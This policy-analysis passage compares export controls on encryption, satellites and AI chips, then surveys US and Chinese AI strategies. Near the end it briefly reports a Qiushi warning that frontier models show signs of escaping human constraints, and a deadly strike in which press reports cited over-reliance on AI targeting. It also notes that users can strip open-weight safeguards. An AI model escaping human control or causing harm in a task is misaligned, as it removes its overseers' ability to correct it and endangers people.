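The National Research Council collected estimates of lost sales, most of them from industry groups. The lowest, $160 million for 1993, came from a National Computer Security Association survey of losses that companies knew about. The Software Publishers Association presented it to the council's committee. In the same year, the Business Software Alliance put the revenue "at risk" at $6–9 billion. The Computer Systems Policy Project, which represented computer manufacturers, estimated that in the year 2000, $3–6 billion in annual sales of encryption products would be exposed, along with $30–60 billion in sales of the computer systems around them.

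The first figure counts sales that companies said they had lost, while the others count sales they might lose. The committee concluded that the size of the affected market was uncertain by a factor of more than 100. It was fairly confident only of the lower end, a few hundred million dollars a year, at a time when the American information technology market was worth about $193 billion.

Better surveys would have helped only a little, because lost sales are hard to identify and measure. A foreign customer that expects licensing trouble may never invite an American company to bid, so the company doesn't know it lost a sale. Or the company may bid and lose to a competitor for several reasons, none of which the customer mentions. It is also unclear how much of a product's price to count, because few people bought a spreadsheet program for its encryption, but some companies would not buy one without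 it.

The German company Brokat illustrates the larger kind of loss. It offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and within about four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a 1998 report by an advisory committee to the US government. Encryption accounted for at most a tenth of its revenue, so an estimate that counted only encryption sales would have missed most of its business.

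The Commerce Department and the NSA published the government's own study in January 1996. The NSA had as much of an interest in the result as the trade associations had in theirs. The study found that American software still dominated world markets and that no foreign company sold general-purpose software with encryption, but it acknowledged that export controls may have discouraged American companies from improving their products' security.

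By the end of the decade, American encryption products had more foreign competitors. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of them used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. They judged that foreign products were on average about as good as American ones.

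The researchers found the products by posting requests on mailing lists, searching the web and reading trade publications. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for a security software company. The count also doesn't measure sales. When the National Research Council examined brochures from an earlier version of the survey, it found several products with serious flaws, including a British one that accepted a one-character key. The researchers behind that version had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of the products. So the survey is good evidence that a foreign buyer could find strong encryption in 1999, but much weaker evidence that most foreign buyers had stopped needing American products.

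### Europe declines to follow

American controls would have worked better if other countries had adopted them too, so in the mid-1990s the US government tried to persuade its allies to support key recovery. In March 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, issued guidelines saying that governments *may* provide for lawful access to keys or messages, but did not recommend it. That October the European Commission warned in a paper on trust in electronic communication that restrictions could keep law-abiding companies and citizens from protecting themselves, while criminals would still find ways to use encryption. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey from a coalition of civil-liberties groups, counts the OECD guidelines and a 1997 European ministerial declaration as arguments for liberalisation.

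Washington had more success in December 1998 with the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 33 countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Its members agreed to exempt mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits. This implied that they would control anything stronger, which several had not done before. If they had all followed through, American companies would have faced fewer competitors selling stronger products, much as the cartel of nuclear suppliers had reduced competition over reprocessing plants. But each country kept the right to apply the agreement as it saw fit.

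European governments soon had a reason not to apply encryption controls strictly. In 1999 a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, a network through which the United States and its English-speaking allies intercepted commercial satellite traffic. Many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying on European companies. Diffie and Landau write that governments with policies as different as Denmark's and France's now agreed that they needed encryption to protect themselves from American intelligence. American security policy had therefore increased European demand for the encryption products that the United States was trying to suppress.

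### Washington gives way

In September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would lift most of the controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued on 14 January, allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers, and to sell retail products to governments as well.

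The government kept some controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists a review of each product before sale, reports on exports afterwards, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. Exports to seven states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism remained restricted. Equipment for protecting large communications networks did not qualify as retail. Foreign national networks are the main target of American interception, so the government kept the controls that were most useful for intelligence and dropped those on ordinary customers.

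The EU went further in June 2000, when its Council removed most licensing requirements for encryption exports among member states and to a group of close partners that included the United States. The White House announced a matching policy on 17 July, and the final rule took effect on 19 October. According to the Federal Register (2000), in which the US government publishes its regulations, the aim was to ensure that American companies "are not disadvantaged" by the European changes. For exports to the EU and eight other countries, the rule abolished the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private customers. Companies that commented on the January rules had asked Washington to match whatever the EU did.

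Europe changed American security policy here by allowing its own companies to sell more freely, without closing its market or imposing any condition on American products. This is a different kind of leverage from the AI Act's, and it required companies with competitive products, which Europe mostly lacks in frontier AI.

### Why the policy changed

Foreign availability explains the reversal. An export control is useful only against people who cannot get a comparable product elsewhere, and most of the sales it costs are to people who can. Suppose complete control is worth 10 to the government and foreign sales worth 20 depend on strong encryption. Let *a* be the share of foreign users who would buy a comparable foreign product, while the rest accept the weak American version. The control is then worth 10(1 − *a*) and costs 20*a*. When *a* is 0.1, it is worth 9 and costs 2. When *a* is 0.6,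 it is worth 4 and costs 12. The control stops being worthwhile once *a* passes one third. If the government values complete control at 1,000 instead of 10, the control remains worthwhile until *a* reaches about 98 per cent.

The timing only partly fits this explanation. Foreign companies were selling encryption by the early 1990s, and in 1996 Clinton refused to let the availability of foreign products decide the matter. But most of those early products were stand-alone programs, which people use less than encryption built into a browser or an email program. The growth of the internet later in the decade gave many more people a reason to want encryption, and the spread of open-source software, whose code anyone may copy and change, made it easier to get. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it. Both developments raised *a*, and the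 internet also raised the value of the sales at stake.

Lobbying better explains the exact date of the change. New America, a Washington think tank, emphasises a long, coordinated campaign by industry groups, privacy advocates and technical experts from across the political spectrum. By 1999 a House bill to free most encryption exports had passed five committees and was heading for a vote. The administration announced its own change just before the vote, which let it keep the power to tighten the rules later. Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. But the campaigners' main economic argument was that foreign competitors were taking American sales, so lobbying and foreign availability are not really separate explanations.

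The courts probably mattered less. Bernstein's victories threatened the controls on source code, and the government had good reason to change the rules before the Supreme Court could strike them down. But a ruling on the right to publish code would not necessarily have freed finished commercial products from export controls, and those products made up most of the trade.

The most damaging objection to the claim that commerce defeated security is that the security agencies changed their minds. Landau (2014), in *Under the Radar*, describes how the NSA shifted in the mid-1990s from delaying the use of encryption to helping American companies protect their networks. It also came to support looser export rules. Landau attributes this to changes in the communications industry and to the military's new tasks after the Cold War, which made the security of private networks a national security priority.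 The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and manufacturers would put strong encryption into it only if they could sell the same product abroad. In the bargaining model, this gave foreign sales a positive *e*, because they supported American security as well as company profits.

The NSA did not fully accept strong encryption. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that in the 2000s the agency had promoted an encryption algorithm that it could break. It may have found strong encryption easier to accept because it expected to find other ways to get at the data. Diffie and Landau offer another reason for the agency's silence. The government had publicly justified its proposals by pointing to terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, so the proposals came to serve the police more than the intelligence agencies, which then lost interest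 in defending them.

These explanations fit together reasonably well. Foreign products and the internet made the controls less useful and more expensive, the campaign in Congress forced a decision in 1999, and the NSA no longer had a strong reason to resist. The encryption record therefore supports the control claim until about 1998 and counts against it afterwards. For most of the 1990s, Washington accepted a commercial loss of unknown size to protect its ability to intercept messages. It gave up much of that protection when the controls were providing less security and the NSA itself saw advantages in stronger encryption. Governments may be willing to accept large commercial losses for control, but they seem much less willing to keep accepting them once the control has stopped working.

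The encryption record offers little evidence on the refusal claim, because no large foreign market required American companies to change their encryption as a condition of entry. The closest thing to a refusal was that customers did not want products to which the US government held a key.

### Could foreign availability do the same for AI?

Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP more or less alone, on an ordinary computer. A frontier model requires vast computing power, so a government can slow foreign competitors by restricting the supply of advanced chips, which was never possible with encryption. This seems to favour lasting control, but Chinese companies publish the trained parameters, or weights, of models only months behind the American frontier, so anyone with enough computing power can run them.

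The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a broad index of capabilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, from Amazon, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, whose earlier estimate Kaltheuner used against *Europe 2031*, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

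Other tests show a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Raschka also points out that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would also matter to a government worried about military uses.

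The evidence on hacking is closer to what worries security agencies. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, by British and American government institutes in July. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British institute, AISI, reports that Kimi K3's successor matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks built for testing attacks. Moonshot published the new model's weights in November, about five months after the American model appeared. AISI had estimated in July that the lag on such tasks was four to seven months, down from six to ten months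 for most of 2025, and thinks the lag has broadly held since then.

An American export control on that June model would have kept this level of hacking ability from foreign users for roughly five months, whereas the encryption controls delayed strong products for years. By this measure, foreign availability already limits what Washington can achieve by controlling any particular AI model. Published weights are also as hard to take back as the PGP source code was, and users can remove a model's safeguards.

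But a lag of several months means something different for AI. Encryption only has to be good enough. Once a foreign government has a sound 128-bit product, a better American one doesn't help the United States read its messages, and *a* can approach 1. AI models compete with each other, so a model that matches last summer's American frontier may lose to this winter's. If leaders believe that a lead of a few months could be decisive, an open-weight model three months behind does little to change their minds. For the newest models *a* stays low, and a government that values control at 1,000 rather than 10 will keep that control even when *a* is quite high.

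For most customers, the comparison with encryption works better. A European bank that wants help writing software can probably manage with a three-month-old model, just as German banks could with Brokat. If the US government kept the best models in the United States, or if American developers left Europe to avoid its rules, many of their customers could switch to such a substitute.

But the substitute is less convenient than a downloaded encryption program. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, which means about three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.5 terabytes, so running the model at a useful speed requires a group of expensive AI chips. Europe would need enough of these chips to serve the customers that American companies left behind. Nobody could have withdrawn the mathematics behind strong encryption, but Europe would depend on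 Chinese developers continuing to publish their weights. A company that becomes competitive enough to sell its best model at a high price has less reason to give the next one away.

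## Satellites and AI chips: export restrictions whose cost was measured

Estimates of what the encryption controls cost American companies differed by a factor of more than 100. There is better data on the losses from two other American restrictions, on commercial satellites and on AI chips for China. The government surveyed satellite companies about their losses, and securities law requires Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to disclose large losses to its shareholders. The Netherlands, under American pressure, imposed a related restriction on exports by ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-making machines.

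### Why satellites became munitions

In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial communications satellites from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's milder list, as it did with civilian encryption at the end of that year. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite had crashed just after take-off, and engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes joined Chinese engineers in reviewing the accident. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) recounts that, according to a Defense Department investigation, this review probably led China to the cause of the failure. (This is the former Bureau of Export Administration.)

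This alarmed Congress because a rocket that launches satellites has much in common with a long-range missile. Its defence bill for fiscal year 1999 put commercial satellites and their parts back on the Munitions List, and the president could not move them again without another act of Congress. A House committee later found that Loral and Hughes had committed a serious export violation.

The offence was advice about rockets, given to one country. The remedy covered satellites and satellite parts sold to any country, including allies.

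### Satellites without American parts

American munitions rules apply to any product that contains a controlled American component. If a French satellite included one American part from the Munitions List, its maker needed Washington's permission to sell the satellite to another country or launch it there. European manufacturers therefore began to replace American parts. The company now called Thales Alenia Space advertised a satellite as "ITAR-free", meaning free of parts controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, so that customers could launch it on a Chinese rocket. In 2013 it emerged that an American supplier had mislabelled some parts, and that these satellites had contained controlled components without their maker's knowledge.

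One American company told the Bureau of Industry and Security that foreign contractors had asked it to leave ITAR equipment out of its bids. Another called itself "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries. Altogether, 128 organisations thought the controls had helped to create foreign competitors, and 19 had moved production or research abroad. The ITAR controls helped to create the kind of foreign availability that had weakened the encryption controls.

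### What the satellite rules cost

An earlier study by the bureau, from 2007, found that the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 per cent in 1996–1998 to 41 per cent in 2002–2005. It estimated that the rules cost an average of $588 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006.

For its 2014 assessment, the bureau conducted a compulsory survey and received 3,780 responses. Of the 995 responding organisations that exported space products under the controls, 35 per cent reported losing sales to foreign competitors between 2009 and 2012. Each organisation that reported losses chose a range of dollar values for them. The bureau added up the bottoms of the ranges and then the tops, which gave a total of $988 million to $2 billion, or about $250–500 million a year. Most of the organisations with losses reported less than $2 million over the four years,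 while two reported more than $100 million each.

Companies that want looser rules have a reason to overestimate their lost sales. But as with encryption, the total may also miss sales that companies never knew they had lost.

Other estimates are larger. Breaking Defense, a news site, cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, as finding that US market share fell from about 70 per cent to under 30 per cent by 2008. It also cites an Aerospace Industries Association estimate that the United States lost $21 billion in satellite manufacturing revenue from 1999 to 2009. That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the bureau's figure for 2003–2006. Neither source was disinterested. The association represents the companies that wanted the rules changed, and a former Lockheed Martin executive co-chaired the working group behind CSIS's *Health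 of the U.S. Space Industrial Base*.

### The rules and the slump

The telecommunications crash of 2000–2002 would have hurt satellite makers under any export rules, because their customers stopped ordering. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the world market shrank from 100 to 60 while the American share fell from 63 to 41 per cent. American revenue would then drop from 63 to about 25. Had the American share stayed at 63 per cent, revenue would still have dropped to about 38. The slump would therefore explain about 25 of the 38 lost, and the loss of market share the other 13.

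Market share measures the effect of the rules better than revenue does, because a slump that hit every manufacturer equally would leave shares unchanged. But other events also affected the American share. In the late 1990s American companies built most of the satellites for two huge telephone networks, Iridium and Globalstar. Both networks went bankrupt, and no similar orders followed for years, so the 63 per cent comes from an unusually good period for American industry. Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, also had technical faults in some of its satellites, and European companies merged into stronger competitors.

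The 22-point fall therefore probably overstates the effect of the rules. Customers' complaints are good evidence that the rules did some of the damage, but they don't show how much. Defense Daily describes a survey in which over 70 per cent of American manufacturers blamed ITAR for lost sales. This measures how widely the industry felt the rules, and a company that loses an order may prefer to blame the government rather than its own product.

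Small companies seem to have suffered most in proportion to their size. According to SpaceNews, a report that drew on a government survey of more than 200 companies found that the restrictions especially hurt second- and third-tier suppliers, because they needed exports to help pay for research.

### Looser rules for allies

In 2009 President Obama ordered a review of export controls. The review concluded that the government was trying to protect too much. In early 2013 Congress restored the president's authority over satellites. Officials then kept an item on the Munitions List only if it was inherently military, or if it gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage and was available almost exclusively from American suppliers. In 2014 control of most commercial communications satellites, the less capable imaging satellites and a great many parts moved to the Commerce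 Department.

Thirteen of the top twenty destinations for American space exports qualified for an exception that let companies ship many of these items without applying for a licence. China did not qualify, and the law that let the president loosen the rules also imposed a policy of denial on exports of these items to China. Ten years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024) relaxed the requirements again for countries with close relations to the United States.

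For fifteen years the United States had lost orders from countries such as Canada, Japan and France while trying to keep technology from China. The reform ended most of those losses and left the original purpose of the controls almost intact. The lost sales had also become a security problem, because the armed forces depend on satellites from the same companies. Breaking Defense complained that the barriers had turned the industry into an arsenal that depended almost entirely on military orders. In the bargaining model's terms, foreign sales had a positive *e* here, as they did for encryption.

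### Chips made for China

The American limits on AI chips have been aimed at China from the start. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required licences for chips that exceeded limits on computing speed and on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the department rewrote the limits to cover those versions too, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had much less processing power but enough memory to run finished models well.

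Nvidia's annual reports suggest that these early limits slowed its growth in China without shrinking its business there. Revenue from China rose from about $7 billion in fiscal year 2022 to about $17 billion in fiscal year 2025, while its share of Nvidia's total fell from 26 to 13 per cent. (Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January of the year they are named after.)

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. The restriction also covered a chip from its rival AMD, and Nvidia first expected a charge of $5.5 billion (Fortune, 2025). The final charge was $4.5 billion, for unsold chips and supplies that Nvidia had committed to buy. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the restriction and could not ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It expected to lose a further $8 billion in sales the following quarter, according to Alpha Spread's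 summary of its investor call, *Q1-2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

Nvidia lost $10.5 billion in sales over two quarters, or about 5 per cent of its revenue for the year. Adding the $4.5 billion charge would count some of the loss twice. If a company has already spent $4 on chips that it would have sold for $10, a ban leaves it $10 worse off, not $14.

The charge was large because Nvidia had made a separate version, the H20, for one market. It could have offered its ordinary chips to other customers, but few buyers with access to better chips wanted an H20. A company that makes a separate version for one market can be left with stock it can hardly sell if that market closes.

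### A share of the revenue

The H20 restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 the US government said it would grant licences, and in August President Trump announced that the government would receive 15 per cent of the sales revenue in return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to talks in which the United States sought rare-earth magnets from China. If that is right, China regained access to the chips partly by threatening to withhold supplies, which is a different kind of pressure from closing its market.

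Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had campaigned against the controls for years, arguing that they would encourage Chinese competitors and shut American companies out of the market (Fortune). But the reopening did little for Nvidia. Chinese officials questioned whether the H20 contained a hidden way to track or disable it, and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of the annual report it files with the US securities regulator (*Form 10-K*, 2026), puts revenue under these licences at about $60 million. A 15 per cent share of that would be $9 million.

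On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the H20's peak processing performance, but it was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, which Nvidia still could not sell to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the decision followed a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang.

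In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications to export H200 chips to China case by case. An exporter had to show, among other things, that the sales would not delay American customers' orders, and its shipments to China could not exceed half of its American sales. The chips also had to pass through the United States for inspection, which made them subject to a 25 per cent import tariff. The government probably chose this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

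### Beijing holds back

American officials now seemed to want the sales more than Chinese officials did. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to approve them faster. By May the bureau had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) noted that Beijing had not formally approved the imports. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

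In August China let in the first deliveries case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, most of each company's allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. That month Nvidia was still forecasting no sales of AI processors to China for the quarter ending in October, but it sold $2.4 billion of them there, about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter. If customs officers valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff brought the American government about $600 million.

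On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She did not say why or for how long. AsiaOne reports that Beijing has restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong earlier that month. Chinese companies needed more and more computing power, so the government was holding back its own AI developers in the short run to protect a domestic chip industry, a strategic sacrifice at least as striking as any Washington imposed on Nvidia.

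### The Senate hearing

On 3 December 2026 Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he accepted that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. He also made a strategic argument for selling more chips abroad, that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. Under questioning, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

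Smuggling reduces both the strategic benefit of the controls and their cost to Nvidia. A smuggled chip gives China computing power that the controls were supposed to deny, but Nvidia has still sold it to somebody. Official sales to China therefore understate what the company earns from Chinese demand, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused people in the chip business of putting profit before security. Scott also complained that Chinese developers rent time on advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Warren blamed the Trump administration as well as Huang. Congress therefore does not share the administration's willingness to sell chips to China, and a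 later government could well reverse that policy.

### ASML and American pressure

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. In 2018 it had a Dutch licence to export one to China. American officials lobbied against the sale, the Dutch government did not renew the licence, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

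In early 2023 the United States persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of more equipment. From September that year, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export the more advanced of its deep ultraviolet machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. The United States also had some legal leverage, because ASML's machines contain American parts. In October 2023 it used that leverage to claim control over exports of two older models to certain Chinese factories. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models in 2024.

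In January 2024 ASML expected the new rules to affect 10 to 15 per cent of its China sales. Those sales had been about €7.3 billion in 2023, which implies a loss of roughly €0.7–1.1 billion a year. But its total sales to China rose to about €10.2 billion in 2024, because Chinese chipmakers bought large numbers of the machines that were still allowed, some probably for fear of further restrictions. The older EUV ban may cost ASML much more, but the amount is harder to estimate because ASML never had any EUV sales in China. China would surely have bought many of these machines, which cost well over €100 million each, although for years ASML could not make enough of them for its other customers.

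The Netherlands changed its export policy partly because of pressure from an ally that controlled some of the parts and could offer or withhold intelligence and military ties. The pressure did not depend on ASML's access to American customers.

### What governments gave up

| Restriction | Duration | Estimated loss | Who bore it | Who pressed for a change | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
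| Satellites under munitions rules | 1999 to 2014, longer for China | $588 million a year in 2003–2006, $250–500 million in 2009–2012 | American manufacturers, especially small suppliers | Industry associations, for looser rules | Eased for allies |
| Nvidia's H20 | April to July 2025 | $10.5 billion of sales in two quarters | Nvidia | Huang, for looser rules | Licences for a share of revenue |
| Nvidia's H200 | Until January 2026 | No reliable estimate | Nvidia and Chinese AI companies | Huang for looser rules, senators for tighter ones | Licences with a tariff, then few imports |
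| ASML's machines | EUV since 2019, others since 2023 | 10–15% of China sales for the 2023 rules | ASML and Chinese chipmakers | US government, for tighter rules | Still in force |

These cases support the control claim, since governments knowingly accepted measurable losses. But the losses were small for the states involved. Satellite sales of $588 million a year were worth less than 0.005 per cent of American GDP at the time. Nvidia's $10.5 billion was a serious loss for one company, but it had plenty of other customers and its revenue still grew by 65 per cent that year. Giving up sales in these circumstances does not show that a government would give up a market its leading companies need to fund research. The satellite industry did need foreign sales to fund research, and the damage to it became an argument for easing the rules.

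The H200 decision is evidence against the view that Washington already treats AI as decisive. The administration let China, America's main rival, buy a much better chip than the one it had restricted eight months earlier. It may have judged that older chips posed little danger as long as China could not buy the newest ones. Or it may have accepted Huang's view that Chinese dependence on American chips is an advantage, in which case the sale was also a strategic choice. The revenue can hardly have been the reason, since $600 million is trivial for the federal government. Lobbying and the wider bargain with China seem more likely explanations, and neither fits a government that values its lead in AI above everything else.

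The sellers in these cases wanted to stay in the market, but their own government or an allied one stopped them, so the cases are not evidence about the refusal claim. Nvidia repeatedly redesigned its chips to comply with American rules so that it could keep selling in China. Beijing had not asked for the changes. When Beijing did intervene, it decided whether Chinese companies could buy the chips and did not tell Nvidia how to develop them.

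Chip tracking could still create a conflict between security and access to the Chinese market. Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. If Congress required every exported chip to report its location and Beijing banned chips that did, Nvidia could not obey both governments, and Washington would have to decide whether the security benefit was worth losing the Chinese market.

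## Official strategies: what Washington and Beijing want from foreign AI markets

Washington has not yet had to choose between a chip-tracking law and the Chinese market, but both it and Beijing have published a good deal about what they want from AI and foreign customers. Market leverage depends partly on whether leaders think AI will decide wars and whether they think they can do without foreign buyers.

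Officials write strategies for Congress, allies, rivals and the AI industry, so these documents show declared aims, which may be bargaining positions. Washington has a reason to exaggerate AI's military importance when it bargains, but it gains nothing in a dispute with Brussels by admitting that it wants European customers. Such admissions therefore deserve more weight than its claims about military importance, although officials may also make them to please companies that want to export.

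### What Washington writes about AI and war

In October 2024 President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024). It described the loss of the American technological edge as a grave threat to national security, and listed radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion as earlier sources of such an edge. All three greatly helped American forces, but none let the United States prevail over every rival.

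The memorandum also required a government institute to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, with the developers' agreement, before and after release. Biden's officials therefore thought some testing was compatible with keeping the lead. They worried more about disclosure. The memorandum lists technology-transfer requirements among the ways foreign actors might obtain American AI secrets. The officials had competitors in mind, but a later government could raise the same objection to Europe's documentation duties.

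President Trump's language is stronger. In the preface to *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), he wrote that breakthroughs in technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power" and called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It accepted that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do what its users intend. A White House fact sheet from June 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, promises "technological overmatch against every adversary". The directive also rescinded Biden's memorandum, according to Particle.news' *Trump Orders Rapid AI Integration Across U.S. Military and Intelligence*.

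The Pentagon wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. If a developer delayed a release worldwide to satisfy a European rule, the American military would probably get the model late too, but a delay only in Europe would not affect the military's access. The Pentagon also plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing in AI, so it has an interest in those companies' revenue, including revenue from Europe.

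None of this amounts to a belief in decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, describes a "dominance doctrine" with two steps. First, AI takes over AI research, so even a small lead keeps growing. Then the leader uses its AI to develop weapons that can cheaply neutralise every opponent's defences. The Pentagon's strategy contains neither step. In it, the Pentagon expects AI to "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade", a large claim but much weaker than the dominance doctrine.

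In 2024, an official body that advises Congress on China came closer to the doctrine by recommending a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite this recommendation in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but doubt that Washington is consistently racing. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and point to Washington's decision to let China buy better Nvidia chips.

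Trump's statements have varied, mostly on how dangerous AI is. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Later that month, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The guardrails remark fits the bargaining model quite well, since in it Trump accepts a constraint with a small *d* and rejects one with a large *d*, although it concerned rules that Washington would write itself.

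On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition agency, will lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump described AI as bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet but did not specify the force's powers (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Its planned contacts include AI companies, religious organisations and consumers (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Choosing an intelligence chief as one of its leaders suggests that Trump sees AI partly as a security matter, but the force does not look like a wartime weapons programme.

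The war with Iran better shows how much the military now values AI. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Commanders clearly valued the speed, though it may have made mistakes more likely. But choosing targets quickly against a much weaker opponent falls far short of being able to disarm China.

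### China's plans and warnings

China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national AI plan in 2017. The plan called AI a strategic technology that would shape the future, linked it to national security, and set the goal of making China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), published by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, finds that Chinese policy has been consistent since then, but now also emphasises spreading AI through the economy as well as developing it. A 2025 State Council plan, for example, set a target of over 90 per cent for the use of AI agents and similar applications by 2030.

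The Chinese armed forces also want AI. A 2019 defence white paper described "intelligentised" warfare as on the horizon, and the Communist Party's 2022 congress called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces. But Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the narrative of such a race. Public documents can't rule out a secret programme, though a shortage of advanced chips would make one hard to run.

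In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not set policy, and its call for global rules may be meant to slow American AI development. But if Chinese leaders believe its warnings, they have a reason to accept constraints that their rivals also accept, as in the racing model of Roussel and colleagues.

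### If AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform economies over decades, as electricity did, because organisations must change how they work before they benefit much. Amadori and colleagues describe a related "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over many human tasks but gives no country weapons that let it prevail over all others. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

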